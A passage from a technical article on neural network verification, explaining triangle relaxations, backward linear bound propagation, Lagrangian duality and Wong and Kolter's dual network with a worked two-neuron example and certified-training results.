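# Optimized relaxation slopes and Lagrangian dual bounds for neural network verification

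## The verification problem, its linear relaxation and weak duality

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given region. Testing cannot do this, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier is a program that looks for a proof by computing a lower bound on the network's output over the region and comparing it with the requirement. The bound depends on parameters that the verifier can choose within certain limits. In some methods, these are the slopes of straight lines that replace the network's nonlinear parts. In others, they are the multipliers of a Lagrangian dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a penalty. Every permitted setting gives a correct bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others, and since 2017 researchers have developed methods that search for good settings with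 an iterative optimizer.

A requirement must be exact before anyone can prove it. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) remarks that it would be extremely hard to state formally which pictures show a dog, but easy to state that a small change to a picture should not change its label. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) gives the general form of a requirement, which is that for every input $x$ in a set $X$, the output lies in a set $Y$. For robustness, $X$ contains all inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a reference input, and $Y$ contains the outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other label.

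### Verification as a minimization

Robustness turns into a minimization if one subtracts the score of a rival label from the score of the correct one. The difference is a single number $f(x)$, and the rival never wins on $X$ exactly when the minimum

$$p^*=\min_{x\in X} f(x)$$

is positive. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, set the problem up this way, with one minimization per rival label. A requirement of the form $f(x)>c$ fits too, since one can subtract $c$ from the output. So verification comes down to finding the sign of a minimum.

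A verifier can often determine the sign of $p^*$ without computing its value. A positive lower bound $b\le p^*$ proves that $p^*$ is positive, and a single input with $f(x)\le 0$ proves that it is not. If $b$ is negative and the verifier finds no such input, it returns "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. The bounds below are all sound, but completeness requires extra computation.

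One small network will serve as the example throughout. It has one input and two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

Write $z_1=2x+1$ and $z_2=x+1$ for the inputs to the two activations. For $x<-1/2$, neuron 1 is off and $f(x)=-(x+1)$, which falls from 0 to $-1/2$. For $x>-1/2$, neuron 1 is on and $f(x)=x$, which rises from $-1/2$ to 1. The true minimum is therefore $-1/2$, at $x=-1/2$, so the property to prove, $f(x)>-0.6$, holds with a margin of only 0.1.

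Interval arithmetic gives the bound that takes the least computation. It propagates a range of values forward through each operation separately. The output of neuron 1 lies in $[0,3]$ and that of neuron 2 in $[0,2]$, so $f(x)\ge 0-2=-2$, which is far too low to prove the property. The bound combines the lowest value of neuron 1, which occurs only when $x\le -1/2$, with the highest value of neuron 2, which occurs only at $x=1$, and no input satisfies both conditions.

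### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

A ReLU network is linear wherever the on/off pattern of its neurons stays the same. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, points out that once every neuron's state is fixed, checking the property is a linear program (the minimization of a linear function under linear inequalities). But $n$ neurons can have $2^n$ patterns, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that solvers which go through the cases one by one are practical only for very small networks. The networks they wanted to verify, prototypes for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, have 300 ReLUs each.

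Katz and colleagues also argued that no clever algorithm is likely to avoid this in general, because verification is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. The idea fits into one function if one writes it as a minimization. Give each Boolean variable an input $x_j\in[0,1]$, write a negated variable as $1-x_j$, let $q_{i1},q_{i2},q_{i3}$ be the three entries of clause $i$, choose some $\varepsilon<1/2$, and take

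$$F(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_{i1}-q_{i2}-q_{i3})+\sum_j\big(\varepsilon-\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x_j)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-1+\varepsilon)\big).$$

No term of $F$ is negative. The term for a variable is zero only at $x_j=0$ and $x_j=1$, and at such points the term for a clause is zero only if the clause is true. So the minimum of $F$ is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and positive otherwise. A fast method for deciding whether the minimum is positive would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

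The original proof had gaps. For example, its condition for forcing inputs towards 0 or 1 also allows $x_j=1/2$. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, like $F$ above. They also traced the difficulty to choosing which linear piece each neuron is on. Once those choices are fixed, the problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, so verification takes polynomial time for any family of networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

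Verification can also be hard for narrow networks. A network of width 1 is easy to verify, but at width 4 the problem is already NP-complete with a single input in $[0,1]$, according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026). The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), which studies networks that run repeatedly on their own output, classes the complementary problem, deciding whether the property holds for every input, as coNP-complete. The same preprint proves that approximating the worst-case output to within any constant below 1/4 is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, a bound that can always be computed in polynomial time must therefore sometimes be loose, so in practice it matters how loose the bound is.

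### The triangle relaxation

The usual way to compute a bound quickly is to replace the feasible set with a convex set that contains it. Enlarging the set can't raise the minimum, so the new minimum is a lower bound on $p^*$.

To do this for a ReLU neuron one needs to know how far its input can range. The *pre-activation bounds* of a neuron are numbers $l$ and $u$ with $l\le z\le u$ for every $x$ in $X$, where $z$ is the input to the activation. If $l\ge 0$, the neuron is always on and its output $y$ equals $z$. If $u\le 0$, it is always off and $y=0$. Both cases are already linear. An *unstable neuron* is one with $l<0<u$, and for these Ehlers proposed three inequalities:

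$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

They define a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$ in the plane of $z$ and $y$, hence the name *triangle relaxation*. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU graph between $l$ and $u$, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron is tighter for those bounds. Its area is $|l|\,u/2$, so halving both bounds reduces the area to a quarter. Good pre-activation bounds therefore matter as much as the relaxation itself.

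In the example, neuron 1 has $l=-1$ and $u=3$ and is unstable, while neuron 2 has $l=0$ and $u=2$ and is always on. The upper inequality for neuron 1 is $y_1\le 3(z_1+1)/4$. At $z_1=0$ the real neuron outputs 0, but the relaxed one may output any value up to 3/4.

The *LP bound* is the exact optimum of the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unnstable neuron, for given pre-activation bounds. In the example, the program minimizes $y_1-(x+1)$, and its optimum is $-1/2$, the true minimum. The relaxation is exact here because $y_1$ has a positive sign in the objective, so minimizing lowers it to $\max(0,z_1)$, the ReLU output. When a neuron's output has a negative sign, minimizing raises it to the slanted top edge of the triangle, which the ReLU function touches only at the edge's two ends. Larger networks contain neurons of both kinds, and their LP bound is generally below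 the true minimum.

### What the linear program costs

The triangle relaxation requires bounds $l$ and $u$ for every neuron. Ehlers first computes bounds by interval arithmetic over the whole network, builds the linear program from them, and solves it twice for each node to minimize and maximize the node's value. The new bounds give tighter triangles, and the procedure can be repeated any number of times.

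For a network of the ACAS Xu size, that means 600 linear programs per round before the one that concerns the property. Salman and colleagues also solved the programs neuron by neuron, to get the tightest pre-activation bounds that the relaxation allows. Programs within one layer are independent and can run in parallel, but they need the bounds of all earlier layers. The experiments, on classifiers for two standard sets of small images, used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact programs took so much computation that the search for the smallest harmful perturbation covered only ten images from each set. The pre-activation bounds depend on the region $X$, so they do not automatically carry over to another image.

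### Backward linear bound propagation

Keeping only one line below and one line above each unstable neuron takes much less computation. These two lines bound the neuron more loosely than the triangle does, but the calculation can be done without a linear programming solver.

The line above is easy to choose. Any line that stays above the ReLU graph must pass on or above the points $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, so the line through those two points lies below all its competitors on the whole interval. It is the top edge of the triangle, and $l$ and $u$ determine it completely. Below the graph no such winner exists. For any number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

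$$\alpha z\le \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\quad\text{for all } z,$$

because $\alpha z\le z$ when $z\ge 0$ and $\alpha z\le 0$ when $z\le 0$. With $\alpha=1$ the line is exact for positive $z$ and wrong by $|z|$ for negative $z$; with $\alpha=0$ it is the reverse. This number $\alpha$, the *lower slope*, is a free parameter, and each unstable neuron has its own.

*Backward linear bound propagation* starts at the output and works towards the input. Suppose the output, or a bound on it found so far, is a linear function $\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)+d$ of one layer's activations. One step through the layer goes as follows:

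1. Where $a_i\ge 0$, replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$ by something smaller, the lower line $\alpha_i z_i$.
2. Where $a_i<0$, replace it by something larger, the upper line $u_i(z_i-l_i)/(u_i-l_i)$, because a negative coefficient turns an upper bound into a lower one.
3. Substitute $z=Wy+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and biases and $y$ is the output of the layer before.

Stable neurons need no replacement, since their ReLU is already linear. The result is a linear lower bound in terms of $y$. Repeating this step layer by layer gives a bound in terms of the input alone, $f(x)\ge A x+d'$. If $X$ is the box of inputs that differ from $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, the minimum of the right-hand side has the closed form $A x_0+d'-\varepsilon\sum_k|A_k|$. Each replacement can only lower the expression, so this minimum is a valid lower bound for any choice of slopes.

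Running the same procedure with a hidden neuron in place of the output gives that neuron's pre-activation bounds, so a verifier can compute all such bounds, from the first layer to the last. The total time is quadratic in the number of layers, according to Salman and colleagues. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a current verifier, and it runs well on graphics processors. The method generally gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it keeps the dependence on $x$ instead of discarding it at every step.

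How should one choose $\alpha$? The usual fixed rule is to take slope 1 if $u$ exceeds $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise. The reasoning behind it is that the area between the upper line and the lower line, over the interval from $l$ to $u$, equals

$$\frac{u(u-l)}{2}-\alpha\,\frac{u^2-l^2}{2}.$$

When $u>|l|$, the area shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, so $\alpha=1$ is best; when $u<|l|$, it grows with $\alpha$, so $\alpha=0$ is best. CROWN, the framework introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and the closely related DeepPoly both adapt the slope to $l$ and $u$ to reduce the line's error. Some earlier methods gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

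The rule looks at one neuron at a time, however, and ignores what the rest of the network does with that neuron. The example shows the damage. Neuron 1 has coefficient $+1$, so its lower line applies, and neuron 2 is exactly $x+1$:

$$f(x)\ge \alpha(2x+1)-(x+1)=(2\alpha-1)x+\alpha-1.$$

On $[-1,1]$ the smallest value of the right-hand side is

$$\alpha-1-|2\alpha-1|.$$

| Lower slope $\alpha$ | Linear lower bound on $f(x)$ | Its minimum on $[-1,1]$ | Proves $f(x)>-0.6$? |
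|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-x-1$ | $-2$ | no |
| 1/4 | $-x/2-3/4$ | $-1.25$ | no |
| 1/2 | $-1/2$ | $-0.5$ | yes |
| 3/4 | $x/2-1/4$ | $-0.75$ | no |
| 1 | $x$ | $-1$ | no |

Since $u=3$ exceeds $|l|=1$, the fixed rule picks $\alpha=1$ and gives a bound of $-1$, which is twice as good as interval arithmetic but does not prove the property. Any $\alpha$ strictly between 7/15 and 3/5 would prove it with the same amount of computation. At $\alpha=1/2$ the $x$ terms of the two neurons cancel and the bound equals the true minimum, even though the relaxation over $[-1,3]$ has a larger area with the line $z/2$ than with the line $z$. Between 2019 and 2021, a line of methods from FROWN to α-CROWN replaced the fixed rule with gradient ascent on the slopes.

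### Weak duality

A verifier can bound a network's output with little computation by replacing each activation function with linear bounds. Lagrangian duality also gives such output bounds, and it explains why the verifier doesn't have to solve a linear program to optimality.

Suppose the task is to minimize $g(v)$ over $v$ in a set $V$, subject to constraints $h_i(v)\le 0$, and call the minimum $p^*$. Choose a *multiplier* $\lambda_i\ge 0$ for each constraint, a price for violating it, and drop the constraints in exchange for the penalties:

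$$q(\lambda)=\min_{v\in V}\Big(g(v)+\sum_i\lambda_i h_i(v)\Big).$$

*Weak duality* is the statement that $q(\lambda)\le p^*$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$. For the proof, let $v^*$ be a solution of the original problem. It satisfies the constraints, so each $\lambda_i h_i(v^*)$ is zero or negative. The minimum that defines $q$ ranges over $v^*$ among other points, and therefore

$$q(\lambda)\le g(v^*)+\sum_i\lambda_i h_i(v^*)\le g(v^*)=p^*.$$

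For an equality constraint $h_i(v)=0$, the penalty is zero at $v^*$ for any $\lambda_i$, so the multiplier may be any real number. The argument does not use convexity, so it holds for the exact verification problem as well as for its relaxation. It does require the exact inner minimum or a lower bound on it, because an approximate minimization that stops above the true minimum can produce a false certificate.

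Apply this to the linear program of the example: minimize $y_1-(x+1)$ subject to $-y_1\le 0$ and $(2x+1)-y_1\le 0$, with $x\in[-1,1]$. (The upper edge of the triangle plays no part, so one can leave it out.) With multipliers $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ the penalized objective is

$$(1-\lambda_0-\lambda_1)\,y_1+(2\lambda_1-1)\,x+\lambda_1-1.$$

Since $y_1$ is now unrestricted, the minimum is $-\infty$, a valid but useless bound, unless $\lambda_0+\lambda_1=1$. When the multipliers do sum to 1, $\lambda_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and the minimum over $x$ is $\lambda_1-1-|2\lambda_1-1|$. This is the formula from the table with $\lambda_1$ in place of $\alpha$, so for this neuron choosing a lower slope is equivalent to choosing a multiplier.

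Solving the dual gives a valid bound even if the solver is stopped early. A method that adjusts the multipliers approaches the optimum from below, so every value it passes through is a valid lower bound. The Lagrangian methods that appeared in 2018 used this property. A linear programming method that moves through points satisfying the constraints instead approaches the optimum from above. If it is stopped early, its value may be higher than the true minimum, so it can't serve as a proof. For a linear program, the best multipliers reach the optimum itself, so solving the dual to optimality gives the same bound as solving the original program.

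### Branch and bound

When the best available bound still fails, a verifier can use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases that together cover every input, computes a lower bound for each, discards the cases whose bound proves the property, and splits the others again. Li and colleagues describe the version that cuts the input box in two along one coordinate, and report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such pieces at once. In the example, with the fixed slope rule, cutting at $x=0$ proves the property on the right half, but the left half gets a bound of $-1$ and needs another cut at $x=-1/2$. A verifier can instead split on an unstable neuron, adding the *split constraint* $z\ge 0$ in one branch and $z\le 0$ in the other. One such split on neuron 1 is enough to prove the property in the example, since $f(x)=x$ with $x\ge -1/2$ in one branch and $f(x)=-(x+1)$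 with $x\le -1/2$ in the other, and both have minimum $-1/2$. But the bound has to use the split constraint. If a verifier replaces neuron 1 by $z_1$ in the first branch but still minimizes over all of $[-1,1]$, it gets $-1$ again.

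## 2017–2018: Wong and Kolter turn the dual problem into a backward network

The example's linear program has only one unstable neuron, and one can find its best multiplier by hand. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018; preprint 2017) derives the dual for ReLU networks of any depth. The dual's multipliers form a second network, which runs from the output back to the input and has one free number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter wanted to train provably robust networks. Training needs a bound for every image at every step, and solving a linear program each time would take far too long. The dual network gives a bound in one backward pass.

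### One multiplier for every constraint

The network's input $y_1$ ranges over the box of half-width $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$. Each layer computes $z_{i+1}=W_iy_i+b_i$, the hidden activations are $y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$, and the network's output is $z_k$. The linear program minimizes $c^Tz_k$, where the vector $c$ has a 1 for the correct label, a $-1$ for the rival label and zeros elsewhere. It uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron, and each constraint gets a multiplier.

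| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $z_{i+1}=W_iy_i+b_i$ | $\nu_{i+1}$, of either sign |
| $y_1\le x_0+\varepsilon$ | $\xi^+\ge 0$ |
| $y_1\ge x_0-\varepsilon$ | $\xi^-\ge 0$ |
| $y\ge 0$ (lower edge of the triangle, left part) | $\mu\ge 0$ |
| $y\ge z$ (lower edge, right part) | $\tau\ge 0$ |
| $(u-l)\,y\le u\,(z-l)$ (upper edge) | $\lambda\ge 0$ |

The last three rows apply to each unstable neuron separately. Here $\mu$ and $\tau$ correspond to $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ in the one-neuron example.

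As in the one-neuron example, the penalized minimum is finite only if the coefficient of every variable is zero. Write $\hat\nu_i=W_i^T\nu_{i+1}$ for the multipliers that arrive at layer $i$ from the layer above. Setting the coefficients to zero gives these conditions:

- For the output, $\nu_k=-c$.
- For the input, $\xi^+-\xi^-=\hat\nu_1$.
- For a neuron that is always off, $\nu=0$, and for one that is always on, $\nu=\hat\nu$.
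- For an unstable neuron, $\nu=u\lambda-\tau$ (from the coefficient of $z$) and $(u-l)\lambda-\mu-\tau=\hat\nu$ (from the coefficient of $y$).

Only constants remain in the objective, and their sum is the bound:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^Tb_i-(x_0+\varepsilon)^T\xi^++(x_0-\varepsilon)^T\xi^-+\sum_{\text{unstable}}u\,l\,\lambda .$$

### Why the upper and lower multipliers are not both needed

The conditions fix everything except how each unstable neuron divides its weight among $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\tau$. Wong and Kolter settle most of this with complementarity, the standard fact that a multiplier in a linear program can be positive at the optimum only if its constraint holds with equality. Except at a corner, a point in the triangle cannot lie on both the upper edge and a lower edge, so either $\lambda=0$ or $\mu=\tau=0$.

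Let $[a]_+=\max(a,0)$ and $[a]_-=\max(-a,0)$. Both are non-negative, and $a=[a]_+-[a]_-$. The condition on $\hat\nu$ now splits in two:

$$(u-l)\lambda=[\hat\nu]_+,\qquad \mu+\tau=[\hat\nu]_- .$$

If $\hat\nu$ is positive, the upper edge takes all the weight. If it is negative, the two lower edges share the weight, and the conditions do not determine how. Call $\alpha$ the fraction that goes to the edge $y\ge z$, so that $\tau=\alpha[\hat\nu]_-$ and $\mu=(1-\alpha)[\hat\nu]_-$. Substituting into $\nu=u\lambda-\tau$ gives

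$$\nu=\frac{u}{u-l}[\hat\nu]_+-\alpha[\hat\nu]_-,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The printed proof has $\mu$ where it should have $\tau$ in this last substitution, but the error only swaps $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The sign convention for the negative part also varies. Wong and Kolter treat $[a]_-$ as a magnitude in the theorem and as a signed number in a later appendix. Liu and colleagues use the signed form throughout, so their formula has $+\alpha$.

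The complementarity step has one exception, which the proof treats as impossible. The upper edge meets the lower edges at the triangle's corners, where $z$ equals $l$ or $u$, and there an optimal solution may need both kinds of multiplier. The formula may then be unable to reach the linear program's optimal bound. Every $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$ still gives a valid bound, because the multipliers the formula defines are never negative and satisfy every condition in the list, which is all that weak duality requires.

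### The dual network and its objective

Theorem 1 of the paper collects these formulas. Start with $\nu_k=-c$ and, for $i=k-1$ down to 1, compute $\hat\nu_i=W_i^T\nu_{i+1}$. At each hidden layer, then apply to each entry

$$\nu=\begin{cases}0 & \text{neuron always off}\\ \hat\nu & \text{neuron always on}\\ \dfrac{u}{u-l}[\hat\nu]_+-\alpha[\hat\nu]_- & \text{neuron unstable.}\end{cases}$$

Backpropagation computes gradients in almost the same way, multiplying by the transposed weights and by 0 or 1 according to whether each neuron is off or on. The dual network differs only at unstable neurons, where it applies a leaky ReLU, which has different slopes for positive and negative inputs. The negative-side slope is the free $\alpha$, which equals CROWN's lower slope.

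The resulting bound is

$$J=-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^Tb_i-x_0^T\hat\nu_1-\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1+\sum_{\text{unstable}}l\,[\nu]_+ ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Its four terms have separate origins:

- The first adds up the contributions of the biases.
- The second is the contribution of the unperturbed input $x_0$.
- The third is the most that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can take away. It comes from choosing $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$ as the positive and negative parts of $\hat\nu_1$, the choice that costs least.
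- The fourth is the price of the relaxation. It equals the sum of $u\,l\,\lambda$ from before, and since $l<0$ it can only lower the bound. A neuron pays it when the objective pushes its output up to the slanted edge.

If no neuron is unstable, the fourth term vanishes and $J$ is the exact minimum, because the network is then linear on the whole region.

In the example, $x_0=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The pass starts with $-1$ at the output, and the output weights $(1,-1)$ turn this into $\hat\nu=-1$ for neuron 1 and $\hat\nu=1$ for neuron 2. Neuron 1 is unstable and its $\hat\nu$ is negative, so $\nu=-\alpha$, and neuron 2 is always on, so $\nu=1$. The input weights 2 and 1 then give $\hat\nu_1=1-2\alpha$. Both biases are 1 and the fourth term is zero, so

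$$J=-(1-\alpha)-|1-2\alpha|=\alpha-1-|2\alpha-1|,$$

the formula that backward linear bound propagation gave.

Liu and colleagues derive the same network without introducing multipliers for the triangle relaxation. They treat the layers as steps of a dynamic program and look for a linear function of each layer's values that bounds the final objective. The coefficients of this function are the entries of the dual network. They maximize the objective, so their inequalities are reversed.

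### The fixed choice of α

Wong and Kolter did not optimize $\alpha$, although Theorem 1 poses the dual as a maximization over it. They set

$$\alpha=\frac{u}{u-l}$$

for every unstable neuron. With this choice the leaky ReLU has the same slope on both sides, so each hidden layer multiplies $\hat\nu$ by a fixed diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 or $u/(u-l)$, and the whole backward pass is a linear function of $c$. Geometrically, the lower line runs parallel to the upper edge of the triangle, and Liu and colleagues note that the resulting dual network is identical to that of Fast-Lin, a bound-propagation method from 2018 that uses such parallel lines.

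The paper also offers a justification based on conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function $g$ is $g^*(s)=\max_v\,(s^Tv-g(v))$. For a function that is 0 on a set and infinite outside it, this is the largest value of a linear function on the set. In this derivation $\nu$ may take any value at first, and an unstable neuron contributes the minimum of $\nu z-\hat\nu y$ over its triangle to the bound. A linear function on a triangle has its minimum at a corner, so the contribution is

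$$\min\{\,0,\ \nu l,\ u(\nu-\hat\nu)\,\}.$$

For $\hat\nu>0$, raising $\nu$ lowers the second entry and reducing $\nu$ lowers the third, so the best choice makes them equal. This happens at $\nu=u\hat\nu/(u-l)$, where the contribution is $l\nu$, as in the fourth term of $J$. The slope on the positive side therefore follows from the conjugate.

For $\hat\nu<0$, Wong and Kolter conclude that $u/(u-l)$ is the largest $\alpha$ that does not worsen the bound, but the corner formula does not show that it is the largest. With $\nu=\alpha\hat\nu$, the second and third entries are $\alpha|\hat\nu||l|$ and $(1-\alpha)|\hat\nu|u$. Neither is negative for any $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$, so no permitted $\alpha$ worsens the bound at the neuron itself. The choice of $\alpha$ matters because of its effect on the layers below, which the conjugate of a single neuron does not capture. The convincing reason to choose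 $u/(u-l)$ is that it makes the backward pass linear.

In the example, $u/(u-l)=3/4$ and the bound is $-3/4$, which is tighter than the $-1$ from the area rule but looser than the $-1/2$ at $\alpha=1/2$. The best value of $\alpha$ lies strictly inside the interval, so $\mu$ and $\tau$ are both positive. By complementarity, both lower edges then hold with equality and $z=0$. This matches the example's minimum at $x=-1/2$, where neuron 1 switches on. Wong and Kolter expected such cases to be relatively rare.

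The free $\alpha$ could still be optimized, though Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that the problem is not concave in this form. Later solvers could also start from Wong and Kolter's solution. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) derives its dual differently, but proves that their solution can be converted into a starting point with exactly the same bound.

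### Computing the pre-activation bounds

Wong and Kolter compute $l$ and $u$ layer by layer, as in backward linear bound propagation, treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output. The first hidden layer needs no relaxation, and its bounds are $W_1x_0+b_1$ plus or minus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of absolute weights in each row of $W_1$. For a neuron in a later layer, $J$ gives the lower bound when $c$ has a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 elsewhere. Changing the 1 to $-1$ gives a lower bound on the neuron's negative, and reversing its sign gives the upper bound.

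We can treat the example's output as such a neuron. To get its upper bound, we start the backward pass with $+1$ instead of $-1$. Neuron 1 now has $\hat\nu=1$ and $\nu=3/4$, neuron 2 has $\nu=-1$, and $\hat\nu_1=2\cdot 3/4-1=1/2$. The four terms of $J$ are $1/4$, $0$, $-1/2$ and $-3/4$, which sum to $-1$. So $-f(x)\ge -1$, which means $f(x)\le 1$, and $1$ is the true maximum.

The linearity lets the algorithm compute the bounds for all layers in one forward sweep. With the fixed $\alpha$, all target neurons share the same diagonal matrices, so the algorithm can build up the matrix products as it moves forward. If the slope at a neuron depended on the sign of $\hat\nu$, it could differ between target neurons, and each target would need its own backward pass.

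The paper acknowledges that this is still the part of the method that scales worst. The bias term of $J$ requires sending only one vector through the network. The third and fourth terms contain absolute values and positive parts, so the algorithm needs the individual entries of $\hat\nu_1$ and $\nu$. To get them, it sends one vector through the network for each input dimension and another for each unstable neuron, starting at that neuron's layer. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

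Interval arithmetic would avoid this cost, but Wong and Kolter found its bounds useless in deep networks. In a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the first output ranges over $[1.81,1.85]$, but the interval bounds were $[-11.68,13.47]$. The relaxation closely reproduced the true set of outputs.

### Training on the bound

Every operation in $J$ is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, including the computation of $l$ and $u$. Wong and Kolter therefore compute $J$ for each rival label and put $-J$ into the loss function in place of the network's output scores. For the usual classification losses, this gives an upper bound on the loss under the worst perturbation, which training then reduces. The certified error is the fraction of images for which $J$ fails to prove that the correct label has the highest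 score throughout the region, so no attack within the region can cause a higher error rate.

The main experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels and two fully connected layers. Some random initializations failed to converge at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so $\varepsilon$ started at 0.05 and rose steadily over the first half of the 100 epochs. The comparison includes PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that uses the gradient of the loss to search for a harmful input inside the region. The true worst-case error lies between the PGD error and the certified bound.

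| Data set | $\varepsilon$ | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Activity recognition | 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
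| Activity recognition | 0.05 | on the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

On MNIST, robust training raises the clean error by 0.73 percentage points, and the certified bound is less than two points above the error under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, the clean error more than doubles. In a separate test on the activity data, with $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0.05 to 1, the certified bound stayed within 0.7 points of the error under a simple one-step attack. But the clean error rose to 47.66% at $\varepsilon=0.25$ and 81.80% at $\varepsilon=1$, so the network is of little use at those sizes even though the bound is tight.

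To measure how much the fixed $\alpha$ loosened the bound, Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for some MNIST networks and compared its optimum with $J$. The two were extremely close on the robustly trained network, but $J$ was much looser on networks with random weights or standard training. This is partly because training on the bound changes the network. In the robustly trained MNIST network, only a small share of the neurons in each hidden layer were unstable, and about 90% of those in the last hidden layer were always off. With few unstable neurons, there are few slopes to choose badly. The close match is therefore weak evidence about networks trained for accuracy alone, where better slopes can tighten the bound most.

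Training took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training of the same network. Wong and Kolter considered the method completely infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, because it needs one vector per input dimension.

### Random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced this computation by estimating the expensive terms. Multiplying a vector's entries by independent standard Cauchy random numbers and adding the results gives a sum that is also Cauchy-distributed, with a spread equal to the vector's sum of absolute values. The median absolute value of several such sums therefore estimates $\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$. A similar estimate works for the fourth term, since $[a]_+=(|a|+a)/2$. The algorithm sends a fixed number of random vectors through the dual network, whatever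 the input dimension, and the work grows linearly with the number of hidden units. An estimate can be too small, which would make $J$ too high, so the estimated bound is not a proof. The method uses estimates during training, but the exact bound can be computed at test time because no gradients have to be stored. On the MNIST network, ten random vectors were enough to match the test error of exact training, with less than a minute per epoch and under 700 MB of memory.

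The same paper extended the dual network to architectures with skip connections and trained a residual network with 107,496 hidden units on CIFAR-10. For $\varepsilon=2/255$ its certified error was 46.1%, compared with 80% for the best earlier result. A cascade, in which each network handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify, lowered the certified error to 36.4% but raised the clean error from 31.7% to 35.9%. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, the perturbation size that most work on attacks considers, the best cascade had a certified error of 71%.

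## 2018: Lagrangian relaxation of the exact problem, with a valid bound at every step

Wong and Kolter replaced every unstable ReLU with a triangle and then took the dual of the resulting linear program. Dvijotham and colleagues instead kept the true activation functions and attached a multiplier to every equation in the network. Their bound relies on weak duality, which does not need convexity, so the method also covers sigmoid and tanh networks. The multipliers in the dual are unconstrained, so a simple gradient-type method can keep improving the bound for as long as time allows. The paper maximizes the violation of a property, so the formulas below reverse its signs.

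### One price for each equation

The notation is the same as for Wong and Kolter's dual, except that the hidden activations are now $y_i=h_i(z_i)$ for any activation function $h_i$. Each linear layer gets a vector of multipliers $\mu_{i+1}$ and each activation layer a vector $\lambda_i$. (In Wong and Kolter's dual, these letters priced the edges of the triangle.) The penalized objective is

$$c^Tz_k+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\mu_{i+1}^T(z_{i+1}-W_iy_i-b_i)+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\lambda_i^T\big(y_i-h_i(z_i)\big).$$

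The inner problem minimizes this over all the $y_i$ and $z_i$ as independent variables, each within a known range: $y_1\in X$, $l_i\le z_i\le u_i$, and $h_i(l_i)\le y_i\le h_i(u_i)$ for an increasing activation. These ranges are redundant in the exact problem, because the equations already imply them. Once the equations are only penalties, the ranges keep the minimum finite.

Setting $\mu_k=-c$ cancels the output $z_k$. The remaining terms then split by variable:

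- The biases contribute the constant $-\sum_i\mu_{i+1}^Tb_i$.
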